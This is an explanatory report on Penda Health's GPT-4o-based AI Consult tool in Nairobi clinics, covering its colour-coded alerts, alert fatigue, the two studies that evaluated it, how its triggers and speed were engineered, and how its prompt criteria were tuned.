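# AI Consult's green, yellow and red alerts in Kenyan primary care clinics

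## The clinics, the tool and the problem of ignored alerts

AI Consult is a checking tool inside the electronic medical record of Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. While a clinician types up a visit, the record software sends the notes to GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model (a program that writes text in response to instructions), and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red alert. Green means no concern. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

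Penda's designers needed a way to warn of serious problems without warning so often that nobody reads the warnings. Medical software has a poor record on this, and a tool that checks every visit at several points has more chances than most to annoy its users.

### Penda Health and its clinical officers

Penda started in 2012 and runs 16 clinics, which stay open day and night for primary and urgent care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the network has more than 1,000 patient visits a day and over 100 clinical officers. Most of the clinics serve low- and middle-income parts of the city, and they have their own laboratories and pharmacies. In the visits Korom and colleagues studied, the median patient age was about 21, and a quarter of the patients were about four or younger.

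Clinical officers provide most of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Clinical officers see patients independently after a three-year diploma and a one-year supervised internship.

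Clinicians in these clinics work quickly and treat a wide range of illnesses. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says the team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on. Of the patients whom Agweyu and colleagues followed at Penda, 60% had a feverish or infectious illness, 35% a respiratory diagnosis and 28% a gastrointestinal one, and many had more than one diagnosis. Patients also had skin, bladder, joint, heart, neurological and psychiatric complaints. Much of this is routine, which is part of the danger, because an infant with a heart defect waits in the same queue as infants with colds.

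Studies of Kenyan health facilities have found low adherence to national guidelines at several levels of the system. Korom and colleagues list missed second conditions, unnecessary antibiotics and late diagnoses among the frequent errors. They also note that clinics see many patients, that patients arrive late in their illness, and that diagnostic tests are limited. Better access to clinics doesn't fix these problems. According to figures that Agweyu and colleagues cite, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

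### Alert fatigue

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about the patient in front of them. Versions of it go back to the 1970s. A familiar form is the alert, such as a message warning a doctor that the drug they are ordering interacts with another drug the patient takes. An interruptive alert, such as AI Consult's red pop-up, stops the user's work until they acknowledge it.

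A clinician overrides an alert by carrying on without doing what it advised. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines overrides to include ignoring an alert, dismissing it, and clicking "acknowledge" without changing care. By that definition, a Penda clinician who closes a red pop-up and leaves the prescription unchanged has overridden the alert.

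Many overrides are correct because many alerts are wrong or badly timed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples from hospital software. One pop-up reminds doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, but it fires if the doctor opens that task before the pharmacist has finished their share of it. Another, meant for patients coming into the hospital, fires when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Clinicians are right to close both. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alarms too. This tendency to ignore even important warnings after too many unhelpful ones is called alert fatigue.

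Measured override rates are high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The harm this causes is much less clear. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ran from 3.2% to more than 90%, the reasons clinicians most often entered, such as "Will monitor", explained little, and only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at clinical outcomes. Because the figures cover only one type of alert, they show how high override rates can get but don't predict the rate for a tool that checks the whole visit.

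A high override rate also doesn't prove alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues searched for an agreed way to measure fatigue and found 22 systematic reviews that reported statistics about alerts, such as how many there were or how often clinicians accepted them. Only one included a way to tell whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

Ray and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study of several kinds of order alert. Clinicians in it wrongly overrode drug-interaction warnings more than any other kind, although those warnings did not have the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues argue that if the clinicians had just been tired, they would have overridden every kind at about the same rate. They may instead have underrated the danger of drug interactions, or the warnings may have presented it badly. Reducing the number of alerts helps tired clinicians,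 but if the problem is a badly explained danger, it may just remove correct alerts.

Ray and colleagues recommend a stricter test: a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Applying it to AI Consult would require knowing how clinicians respond to well-founded red alerts in the early weeks and whether they respond as well later. A single override rate, however low, wouldn't show whether responses had declined.

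In 2005, Kawamoto and colleagues published a systematic review of trials that looked for the features critical to the success of decision support. Korom and colleagues cite it, together with two later studies, as evidence that clinicians follow advice more when it appears automatically at the relevant point in their work instead of on request, and when the system avoids alert fatigue. These two conditions are in tension because automatic advice reaches clinicians who would never have thought to ask for it, but also reaches clinicians who don't need it, many times a day.

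Penda's own aims for AI Consult have the same tension. The tool is supposed to review every visit and every major decision without the clinician having to ask, interrupt only for material risk, and leave the final decision to the clinician. Reviewing this much produces many model responses, and the colors are meant to keep most of them from interrupting the clinician.

### Penda's earlier reminders

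Penda had already tried automatic advice without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into Easy Clinic, its electronic medical record, to show reminders from clinical guidelines during the visit. *Bridging the implementation gap*, a post from around April 2021 by Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, uses childhood diarrhea as an example. The recommended treatment is oral rehydration solution and zinc, yet a 2013 study found that fewer than 40% of children in Kenya used the solution and fewer than 1% used zinc, while many clinicians prescribed antibiotics. At Penda, a clinician who entered a diagnosis of diarrhea with moderate dehydration immediately saw the guideline's suggestions and had to accept or reject them before moving on.

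Korom and colleagues report that guideline adherence at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within 12 months. This comparison calls for some caution because the 40% is a figure for the country, which may differ from Penda's own adherence the year before, and Penda was running other quality programs at the same time. The change is still large, and it came from prompts that clinicians could not skip.

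By about April 2021 the system's prompts covered more than 100 common conditions and around 60% of visits, but their scope was limited because the guidelines depended on the diagnosis. A clinician who entered the wrong diagnosis would get sound advice for the wrong disease, and no rule could anticipate every way of taking a poor history. Korom and colleagues say that significant gaps remained in history-taking, diagnostic accuracy and patient management.

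Prompts also can't fix problems outside the consulting room. Korom describes a clinic that recorded oxygen levels in patients with possible Covid-19 far less often than Penda's other clinics did. One of its pulse oximeters (the clip that reads oxygen through a fingertip) had gone missing, and the staff had locked the other equipment in the pharmacy. They fetched it only for patients who looked very short of breath. Penda learned this because it tracked every clinic's performance on a dashboard and sent someone to ask.

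A decision tree raises an alert only where somebody has written a rule, whereas a language model can respond to free text about any complaint. The decision tree's limit was also a safeguard, because a language model can generate criticisms of almost any set of notes, and somebody then has to decide which ones deserve the clinician's attention. Penda's first language-model version, in February 2024, left that decision to the clinicians, who got feedback only when they clicked for it. The automatic version followed in January 2025.

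### The two studies

Two studies tested the automatic version in the same network, one straight after the other.

| | Korom and colleagues: the rollout study | Agweyu and colleagues: the randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
| Clinics | 15, all in Nairobi County | 16, in Nairobi and Kiambu counties |
| Clinicians | 106 (57 with AI Consult, 49 without) | 103 (52 with AI Consult, 51 without) |
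| Size | 39,849 visits by the paper's headline count | 9,691 patients, 9,347 of them in the main analysis |
| Control group | AI Consult running unseen, in shadow mode | AI Consult disabled |
| Efforts to raise use | Coaching, measurement and recognition from March 1 | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
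| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The rollout study grew out of Penda's decision to introduce AI Consult in stages. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, while their colleagues kept using the usual record. Splitting the staff within each clinic kept the comparison fair, because Penda's clinics serve different populations. The first month was an induction period, with training but no active coaching. On March 1 Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool, which it calls active deployment. The main analysis covers the seven weeks from that date.

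The headline count of 39,849 visits is almost certainly a slip. The two groups contain 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first figure as 20,859, with two digits swapped, which brings the total to 39,849. The difference of 270 visits is too small to affect the findings.

Shadow mode is the most useful part of the design for judging the alerts. In the control group, the software called the model and logged its flags as usual but didn't show them to the clinicians. Penda could therefore compare clinicians who saw red alerts with those who triggered them without knowing. But GPT-4o assigns the flags, so a drop in red flags shows only that the notes meet GPT-4o's criteria more closely. A clinician can achieve that by writing a fuller note without treating any patient differently.

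In a separate assessment of quality, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. They also worked from the written record, so better note-taking could account for part of any improvement in their scores, most obviously those for history-taking.

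OpenAI paid for the rollout study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the physician raters and advised on the tool's further development. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI, ten for Penda and one for Nairobi County, so all but one have an employer with a direct interest in AI Consult doing well. The blind rating and the release of the analysis code give some protection against bias.

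The randomized trial was more independent. PATH (2025), a nonprofit global health organization, announced it on March 11, while the rollout was still under way. The research partners were the Kenya Paediatric Research Consortium and the University of Birmingham. The trial team randomized clinical officers instead of patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool from one patient to the next.

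The study's main outcome was treatment failure, which meant coming back to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group the clinician was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the group, then judged each reported event independently. The team chose the sample size to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% of patients to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. The panel also graded the notes of 2,000 visits and reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, work that bears more directly on the alerts.

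OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, data collection, analysis or write-up. It did give Penda computing credits and technical guidance during AI Consult's development, but Agweyu and colleagues state that Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before the offer. Two of the trial's authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda, so the trial was not independent of Penda. They are also the first two authors on the rollout study.

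Another difficulty is that many of the same clinicians probably took part in both the rollout and the trial. The trial began four days after the rollout ended, and the network had much the same number of clinicians. In the main text, Agweyu and colleagues don't say how many of the control clinicians had used AI Consult before. If the trial's random assignment took no account of the rollout's, about half of the clinicians who had just had the tool for eleven weeks would have been placed in the control group. Many would also have had the chance to use the on-request version during 2024. A configuration error during the trial briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, which the team recorded as 45 protocol violations.

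When Penda switched the tool off, the control clinicians would have kept whatever they had learned from earlier alerts. That would make the two groups more alike and any benefit of AI Consult harder to detect. The rollout study had less of this problem because neither group had used the automatic version before, but its clinicians also shared clinics and could pick up habits from one another.

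## When the tool reads the notes

### Version 1: advice on request

The version of AI Consult that Penda introduced in February 2024 ran only when a clinician clicked a button in the record and picked a type of feedback. A "comprehensive consult" gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, gaps in the history and treatment. Clinicians told Penda early on that this was too long for a busy clinic, so Penda created a "summarized consult" of at most one paragraph. A third option returned a management plan for the diagnosis already entered. In September 2024 Penda added a fourth, "How's my documentation?", which rated the clinician's notes. Every time, the software sent the model everything in the record of the visit so far except the patient's identity, and the clinician could use the answer or ignore it.

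Korom and colleagues put version 1's uptake at about 60% of visits and call that limited. Two other studies of the same software report lower figures. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, went through the logs of all 258,106 visits to Penda between February 1 and October 1, 2024, and found that clinicians had used AI Consult in 56,050 of them, or 21.7%. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over those eight months. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked only at July to September and found that clinicians had used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, or 46.8%.

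These numbers probably differ because they cover different months and different kinds of visit. The logs that Obong'o and colleagues used average about 32,000 visits a month and include visits for dental care or laboratory tests, where few people would think of clicking the button. The safety study's total is closer to 26,000 a month, so it seems to leave out some of those visits. In that study, seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by September. Korom and colleagues don't give a date for their 60% figure, but it would fit the last months of version 1, when use was still rising.

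The rate of use also varied between clinics, from 40.7% at Umoja 2 to 80.6% at Kangemi in September. Every clinic had the same button, so the difference must come from something local, such as the staff, patients, manager or internet connection.

To find out why clinicians did or didn't click, researchers from PATH interviewed staff at eight of the clinics and held a discussion with managers, involving 42 people in total. Obong'o and colleagues mapped the decisions in a typical visit. The first came right after the clinician had gathered the basic facts. If the case looked familiar, the clinician might not use the tool at all. Eighteen of the people interviewed relied on it for many tasks, six used it only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it now and then, often to confirm what they had already decided. Unreliable internet delayed answers and discouraged people from using the tool.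 One clinician compared using it to doing one plus one on a calculator, which takes a bit longer than doing it in your head.

The calculator comparison only works if the clinician can tell which sums are easy. Someone who mistakes early pneumonia for a cold thinks the case is easy and doesn't click. Obong’o and colleagues conclude that clinicians' overconfidence will limit a tool that waits for a request, because they won't ask in some of the visits where it would have helped. Their evidence is indirect. The interviews show that confident clinicians often didn't ask, but the logs can't show whether visits without a click contained more mistakes than the others. Uptake was still climbing, so Penda could have kept the button and trained people harder. But even if uptake had reached Kangemi's 80%, clinicians would still have chosen which fifth of the visits went unchecked.

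Of the four options, the summarized consult drew 61% of all requests, the management plan 23% and the comprehensive consult 15%. "How's my documentation?" accounted for about 1% of requests in September, the month it appeared. Clinicians wanted short answers and had little interest in a critique of their note-taking. Version 2 gives them that critique on every visit, so how often it interrupts them matters more.

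Getting clinicians to ask for advice also didn't ensure that they used it. In the safety study, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which the clinician had requested the comprehensive consult. The clinician changed nothing in response in 62% of them. Often nothing needed changing, since the physicians saw no safety risk in more than half of the original records. But in 362 visits, about a quarter, the clinician stuck with a potentially harmful course even though the model had given helpful advice. The reviewers worked from records, so they couldn't tell whether those clinicians had disagreed, skimmed the answer or already told the patient the plan.

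OpenAI says version 1 had limited uptake because clinicians had to ask for help, and asking interrupted the conversation with the patient. Version 2 removes the need to ask, but whether it still interrupts the conversation depends on when the software calls the model and how quickly the model responds.

### What happens when a clinician leaves a field

Version 2 runs when the clinician moves on from certain boxes in the record. In form software, the box the user is typing in is "in focus", and moving to another part of the screen produces a "focus out" event. Penda and EasyClinic, the company that supplies its record software, set that event to call the model in five places. The lists in Korom and colleagues' appendix show that each call sends the new entry together with everything before it.

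| Field the clinician leaves | What this step adds | What the model checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint (the problem that brought the patient in) | Age, gender, any recorded pregnancy, vital signs, weight, height, arm circumference, complaint | Missing or dangerous vital signs |
| Clinical notes | History and physical examination, in free text | Gaps and contradictions in the notes |
| Investigations | Laboratory tests and scans, with any results | Missing or unnecessary tests |
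| Diagnosis | The diagnosis or diagnoses | Fit with the findings, and anything overlooked |
| Medications | Prescriptions and referrals | Safety and suitability of the treatment |

Because the record builds up, a later check can catch problems that an earlier one couldn't. When the clinician leaves the diagnosis field, the model can compare the diagnosis with the blood count. At the medications step, it can check the dose against the child's weight.

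The record software leaves names and other identifying details out of what it sends to the model. Free text is harder to clean because a clinician can type a name anywhere in it, though Penda trains its staff not to. When Penda's data team checked the notes used in the rollout study, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000, so a few may have reached the model.

GPT-4o then returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. The call runs in the background, so the clinician can go on to the next field. If the clinician later changes an entry, the software calls the model again and the color may change.

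Version 1 mostly left clinicians to decide when the record contained enough to be worth a second opinion. Version 2 checks the clinical notes when the clinician finishes them, usually before the laboratory has done any tests. A model told to look for gaps will readily report the missing results as one. Penda therefore instructs the model three times, in slightly different words, not to penalize missing test results at this step. The repetition suggests that the model kept raising the issue anyway.

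The automatic checks are cheap. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that version 1 cost about half a US cent for each visit in which a clinician used it, assuming one call. Version 2 averaged four cents per patient in the randomized trial. Both figures cover only the model fee and leave out engineering, but they explain how Penda could afford to run several checks on every patient, even though clinicians' attention was scarce.

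### Too late and too early

A warning is a nuisance if it arrives while the clinician is still thinking, and hard to act on if it arrives after the decision. Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient was about to go somewhere else in the building, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. The record would be fairly complete by then, and with only one or two calls per visit, there would be fewer chances to annoy the clinician.

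This design failed in testing because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient. Acting on a red alert then meant taking back something they had just said, in front of the patient. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians found this uncomfortable, which made the advice less useful even when it was right. Penda tried several more designs before settling on the focus-out trigger.

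In one reported case, a clinician had prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic that also treats some gut parasites, to a 17-month-old with watery diarrhea and no parasites in the stool sample. AI Consult returned a red alert on the treatment, and the clinician removed the drug from the plan. With the original trigger, the alert would have come later, as the mother was leaving for the pharmacy to collect the drug.

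Moving the calls earlier caused the opposite problem, and in testing it produced a loop of pop-ups. Suppose a clinician enters a cough as the chief complaint, then starts typing in the clinical notes. A few seconds later the result for the first field comes back red, perhaps because nobody has recorded the child's breathing rate. A pop-up covers the screen, and the clinician clicks to acknowledge it. That click triggers a check of the field the clinician is working in, so the software sends the model a half-written note. The model could return another red because the note has serious gaps, and acknowledging that alert would trigger another call.

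Every alert in such a loop could be a fair assessment of the text the model had received, but the software had sent that text at the wrong time. Korom and colleagues describe the cycle as painful and say that it led to alert fatigue among testers. The engineers fixed it by changing the trigger so that acknowledging an old alert no longer started a check of the current field.

That repair dealt with one false signal, but leaving a field is still only a rough sign that the clinician has finished with it, because clinicians move back and forth within a record. They may start a prescription, go back to the history and then return to the prescription. A comment in the survey at the end of the rollout describes what looks like a remaining case of this problem. When a clinician gives a "stat dose" (one given immediately), AI Consult "flags red saying the management is incomplete". Most likely, the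 clinician had entered the urgent drug first and meant to write the rest of the plan afterward, in which case the tool was interrupting clinicians because they had started with the most urgent task.

Penda could have asked clinicians to mark each section as finished, for example with a "done" button. That would reduce premature checks, but it would bring back the extra click that people skipped in version 1. With the focus-out trigger, some checks run at the wrong time, but nobody has to request them.

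### Getting the answer back in time

A well-timed call to the model is no use if the response takes too long. The clinician keeps typing while the model works, so its response to the diagnosis may arrive after the clinician has chosen the drugs and begun explaining them. The patient is then in the same position as if the pharmacy trigger had been used.

In the first month of the rollout, Penda sent people to watch clinicians at work in every clinic, and they found that many weren't getting feedback in anything close to real time. Responses slowed sharply as the software made more calls at once. Pre-deployment testing had missed the problem because a handful of testers would never have generated that many calls. Shadow mode will have added to the load, since it made calls for the control clinicians too.

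Penda was monitoring more than 8,000 calls a day, or about one every eleven seconds on average, although more would have come at busy times. That is not much traffic for a commercial language model, so the bottleneck was probably in how the record software handled several calls at once. The repair fits this explanation, since Penda kept the same model but rewrote AI Consult's own code, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

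An average of three seconds is fast enough for a clinician who is still thinking about the field they have just left. But Korom and colleagues don't report how long the slowest answers took, and a clinic with a poor connection could have waited much longer. In the survey at the end of the rollout, one clinician still wanted faster answers, and wanted red alerts to appear before the others.

OpenAI also reports that the tool sometimes triggered inconsistently during the slow month. A clinician who seemed to ignore a red alert in February 2025 may have received it too late to use, or not at all. The first weeks of the rollout therefore don't provide a clean baseline for the test of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues recommend.

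Speed also determined which model Penda used. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tend to do better on difficult medical questions but take longer. Korom and colleagues say that Penda cared more about giving clinicians feedback while they could still act on it, so it chose GPT-4o, which was fast and good at following examples. They add that some stronger OpenAI models, including the reasoning model o3, were not yet available during the study.

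The argument makes sense for a tool that responds field by field. If a slower model catches an extra error but reports it after the patient has left the room, the clinician may not be able to do much about it. Still, the paper describes no side-by-side test in the clinics, so nobody knows how many more errors a slower model would have caught or how many clinicians would have stopped waiting for it. Some steps also allow more delay than others. A check on the tests ordered has to come back before the patient walks to the laboratory, but a slower model would have several minutes to review the history while the patient is there.

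Penda can replace the model behind AI Consult without rebuilding the tool, because it uses a general model with written instructions and no special training. Penda has already changed versions once. The rollout used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues list a May 2025 release for the randomized trial.

### Notes written after the patient has left

The focus-out trigger depends on clinicians typing as they go, but some of Penda's clinicians were used to seeing the patient first and writing up the visit later. That habit is understandable with six patients an hour and a queue outside, but it delayed the alerts. A patient might already be collecting medicine from the pharmacy when the clinician entered the prescription and AI Consult first checked it, so a warning could come too late even when the software worked as intended.

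Changing the trigger can't fix this, because the model has nothing to check until somebody types. Penda therefore coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit and to let AI Consult run before sending the patient to the next step. Korom and colleagues call this a major change for some of the staff, and essential if they were to act on the feedback in time. Version 2 had removed the need to click a button, but it still relied on clinicians typing in front of the patient, which for some of them was a bigger demand than a click.

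Late notes also complicate the evidence, because a clinician who completes the record after the patient has left can still respond to a red alert by adding a missed diagnosis or a line of advice. The alert may then turn green, and a physician who rates the visit later will see a better record, even though the patient never heard the advice during the visit. Korom and colleagues don't report how many clinicians wrote their notes late or how many had stopped doing so by the end of the study.

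## How the model chooses a colour

GPT-4o picks the colour of an alert by following written instructions. Penda didn't train a model on past visits to tell safe notes from dangerous ones. Many hospital warning systems give each patient a risk score and raise an alert when the score passes a cutoff, which the designers can adjust. AI Consult has no score or cutoff, so if red alerts come up too often, Penda has to reword the instructions.

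Korom and colleagues published the rollout's five prompts, the instructions given to the language model, with one for each field that triggers a check. The trial team put its own prompt in a public archive. Agweyu and colleagues describe the rollout's tool as almost identical to theirs, so the rollout's prompts are probably a good guide to how the tool worked in both studies.

### What GPT-4o receives and returns

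Every check starts a new conversation with two messages. The first contains Penda's instructions and is the same for every patient at that step. The second contains the patient's record so far.

The instructions first describe the setting, an electronic record used by clinical officers in Nairobi, and then the task, the meaning of each colour, some principles for difficult cases and the required format. They also include few-shot examples, which are sample cases with the desired answers. In one, a four-year-old has a fever of 39°C and a severe headache. The desired answer is red because the child might have meningitis and the notes don't mention a check for a stiff neck, a sign of the disease.

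The five prompts contain 16 such examples, which can't cover every case in primary care. In the prompt for clinical notes, Penda tells the model to treat them as illustrations and use the clinical context. GPT-4o therefore has to extend the criteria to cases that the examples don't cover. For instance, Penda lists sedating antihistamines for young children as a reason for red. In one published case, a clinician prescribed a 26-year-old with a cold a tablet that combined a steroid with a sedating antihistamine. GPT-4o still returned red, citing side effects and lack of benefit, and the clinician switched to other drugs. Extending the criterion made sense here, but the model can also return red for problems that Penda never meant to interrupt clinicians about.

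The model returns its answer in JSON, a structured text format that the record software can read. Each check gets exactly one colour. If a prescription includes one dangerous drug and another that is only second best, the answer should be red, and the message either mentions the lesser problem too or omits it.

The required format puts the colour first. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each depending on the ones before, so GPT-4o chooses a colour before it has written any reason for it. Penda could put the reason first, which would let the model lay out the findings before grading them. This order often helps with tasks that take several steps, and it shouldn't slow the answer much because the text would be about the same length.

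Starting a new conversation each time also means that the model has no record of its earlier alerts or the clinician's responses, because the software doesn't send them. A clinician might close a red alert for a good reason, edit the field later and get the same alert again. The clinician can prevent this by writing the reason in the notes, which the model receives at the next check. This improves the record, but a clinician with a queue may not have time to do it.

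### Criteria for red and yellow

Penda defines the colours separately for each of the five checks. The table paraphrases the definitions of red and yellow. Green means the model found no problem, or only minor omissions.

| Check | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and chief complaint | Signs of a possible emergency, or no vital signs at all | A worrying complaint without clear signs of an emergency, some vital signs missing, or a borderline reading |
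| Clinical notes | A gap or contradiction that prevents a proper diagnosis, such as "no fever" beside a temperature of 40°C | The basics are there, but more detail would help |
| Investigations | An essential test is missing, or a test clearly doesn't fit the complaint | A useful test is missing without serious danger, or a test has little value |
| Diagnosis | The diagnosis conflicts with the findings, or an evident condition is not listed | The diagnosis is plausible but needs confirming |
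| Medications | An unsafe or unnecessary drug, a wrong dose, or a missing treatment or referral that the patient clearly needs | A drug that isn't the first choice, a small change of dose, or a product of doubtful value such as cough syrup |

After the first check, the colours mostly reflect the quality of the clinician's work rather than how sick the patient is. If a child may have meningitis and the clinician has written that diagnosis, with findings that fit but don't prove it, the model should return yellow and advise urgent referral or more tests. If the clinician has overlooked clear signs of meningitis, it should return red. This is reasonable for a safety net, because a clinician who has already thought of meningitis has less need of an interruption. But the yellow alert is a bell that the clinician can ignore, so they may miss the advice to refer the child urgently. The medications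 check gives the model another chance to flag a missing referral, because Penda counts a clearly needed referral as part of the treatment and its absence as red.

At the first check, a red alert can mean that the patient may be in danger, even if the clinician has done everything right so far. In one example, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant gets a red alert because she has a headache, blurred vision and a blood pressure of 170/110, which suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A red alert can therefore mean either an emergency or a missing line in the notes, and the clinician has to read it to find out which.

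Some of the criteria conflict. When a patient has a breathing complaint but no recorded respiratory rate, the definitions at the top of the vital-signs prompt call for yellow, while the principles below them call for red. One of the red examples also describes a child with a cough and difficulty breathing whose respiratory rate is missing. GPT-4o probably returns red more often because two of the three passages support it, but a careful reader couldn't be certain which colour Penda wanted.

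Penda also gives no figure to separate a wrong drug dose, which is red, from a minor dose adjustment, which is yellow. Its yellow example is a five-year-old with mild pneumonia who is getting 125 mg of amoxicillin twice a day for three days. The example leaves out the child's weight, which a prescriber needs to work out the dose, so it doesn't show how large an error has to be to get a red alert.

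### Fitting the instructions to Nairobi

Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models learn mostly from data produced in wealthy health systems, so their advice may not suit the diseases, records and resources of poorer ones. Penda addressed this by writing local knowledge into the prompts. The medications prompt specifies fluid volumes for children with diarrhea at each level of dehydration, and zinc for all of them. It lists nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as first choices for urinary infections in Kenya, and rules out co-trimoxazole as a first choice because of its role in tuberculosis care. Penda also asks the model to consider local disease patterns "without over-indexing on tropical diseases", presumably so that it doesn't suggest malaria for every fever.

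One line in the prompt explains that Zefcolin, a brand sold in Kenya, is a cough syrup. The name resembles that of a cephalosporin antibiotic, and a model that mistook it for one would tell clinicians to stop giving antibiotics for colds when they hadn't prescribed any. Korom and colleagues don't say what prompted the line, but someone probably added it after the model made this mistake.

Arm measurements also had to be explained to the model. Health workers screen young children for malnutrition by measuring the upper arm and recording the result as red, yellow or green. These colours don't match AI Consult's. For example, a yellow arm measurement means moderate malnutrition, but the model should return a red alert if the clinician doesn't list malnutrition as a diagnosis.

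Penda also limits criticism over tests that its clinics can't do. If a patient needs a test that only a larger hospital offers, the model should return yellow and suggest a referral. But the examples don't always fit local conditions. In the red example for investigations, a woman has severe chest pain and her clinician has ordered a stool test. The suggested action includes an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), cardiac enzymes or imaging. Korom and colleagues gave their physician raters a list of what Penda's clinics have, and it includes neither electrocardiograms nor cardiac enzymes. The list may be incomplete, but the example could lead the model to recommend tests that the clinic doesn't have.

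### Three notes and their colors

The published cases show how GPT-4o applied these criteria to real notes.

In the red case, a child of two and a half had vomited four times. The blood test showed hemoglobin of 9.9 grams per deciliter with very small red cells, a pattern typical of iron deficiency anemia. The clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis and didn't mention the anemia. GPT-4o returned a red alert because the diagnosis left out an important finding, and recommended looking for the cause. The clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the record.

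This was a useful catch, since untreated iron deficiency can affect a child's development. It also resembled an example in Penda's diagnosis prompt, in which a patient has a cough, a raised white cell count and anemia, but the clinician lists only bronchitis. Penda requires red in that example until the clinician adds the anemia. The model was applying a rule that treats missing diagnoses of this kind as serious, whether or not the child is in danger that day. A child with this level of anemia usually needs weeks of iron and a search for the cause, which is important but not an emergency. Red alerts are harder to keep rare because they also cover problems that aren't urgent.

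The published alert also didn't flag the tonsillitis diagnosis. The child's strep test was negative, and the notes described the throat as inflamed but without pus or redness. A bacterial infection was still possible, but the evidence for it was weak, and the diagnosis could lead to an unnecessary antibiotic. The final record kept bacterial tonsillitis and added anemia. A clinician who deals with the one problem in a red alert may reasonably assume the rest of the diagnosis was checked.

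The yellow case was a ten-month-old with mouth sores and three days of loose stools. The clinician had described the stools and found no signs of dehydration, but hadn't recorded how often the stools came or how large they were. GPT-4o returned yellow, with an explanation that these details help in judging the risk of dehydration. The clinician then added that the child passed a small, non-watery stool every four to six hours. Yellow fits the criteria well because the missing details were useful, but the examination had already checked for dehydration, the main danger.

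In the green case, a 16-year-old had a fever, a painful throat and pus on the tonsils. The patient tested positive for group A strep, the bacterium that causes strep throat, and the clinician diagnosed strep throat. GPT-4o returned green because the diagnosis matched the findings. Its answer still included a reason and a suggestion to go ahead with penicillin or amoxicillin.

These cases show that choosing a sensible colour depends on Penda having decided in advance what counts as serious. Korom and colleagues chose them to illustrate the tool, so measuring how often the colours are right would require a larger sample.

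### Adjusting the threshold in words

Korom and colleagues found in live testing that the tool's usability depended heavily on the thresholds between colours. When the threshold for red was too low, they could immediately see that the tool gave too many alerts, and they saw a risk that clinicians would start to ignore them.

Incomplete histories caused the most trouble, because GPT-4o kept returning red when the clinician hadn't asked about something. Korom and colleagues admit that the model's requests weren't unreasonable, but meeting them all would have drastically changed how Penda's clinicians write notes. Penda's prompt now describes a "dialed-up threshold", under which a missing detail should turn the alert red only if it bears directly on the complaint. For example, a missing sexual history shouldn't trigger red in a patient with a mild sore throat. If the notes give either the duration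 or the intensity of a symptom, the model should accept both as adequately recorded.

This leniency could lead clinicians to miss a serious condition, as one of Penda's own examples illustrates. A 30-year-old woman has had lower abdominal pain for three days, and the notes contain nothing about her periods. The model is meant to answer yellow and advise the clinician to ask about her periods and any urinary symptoms. Most such patients will have something minor, but the possible causes include ectopic pregnancy, in which a pregnancy grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The clinician could leave the yellow alert unopened and never ask. The check on investigations might still flag the lack of a pregnancy test, though Penda doesn't say so explicitly.

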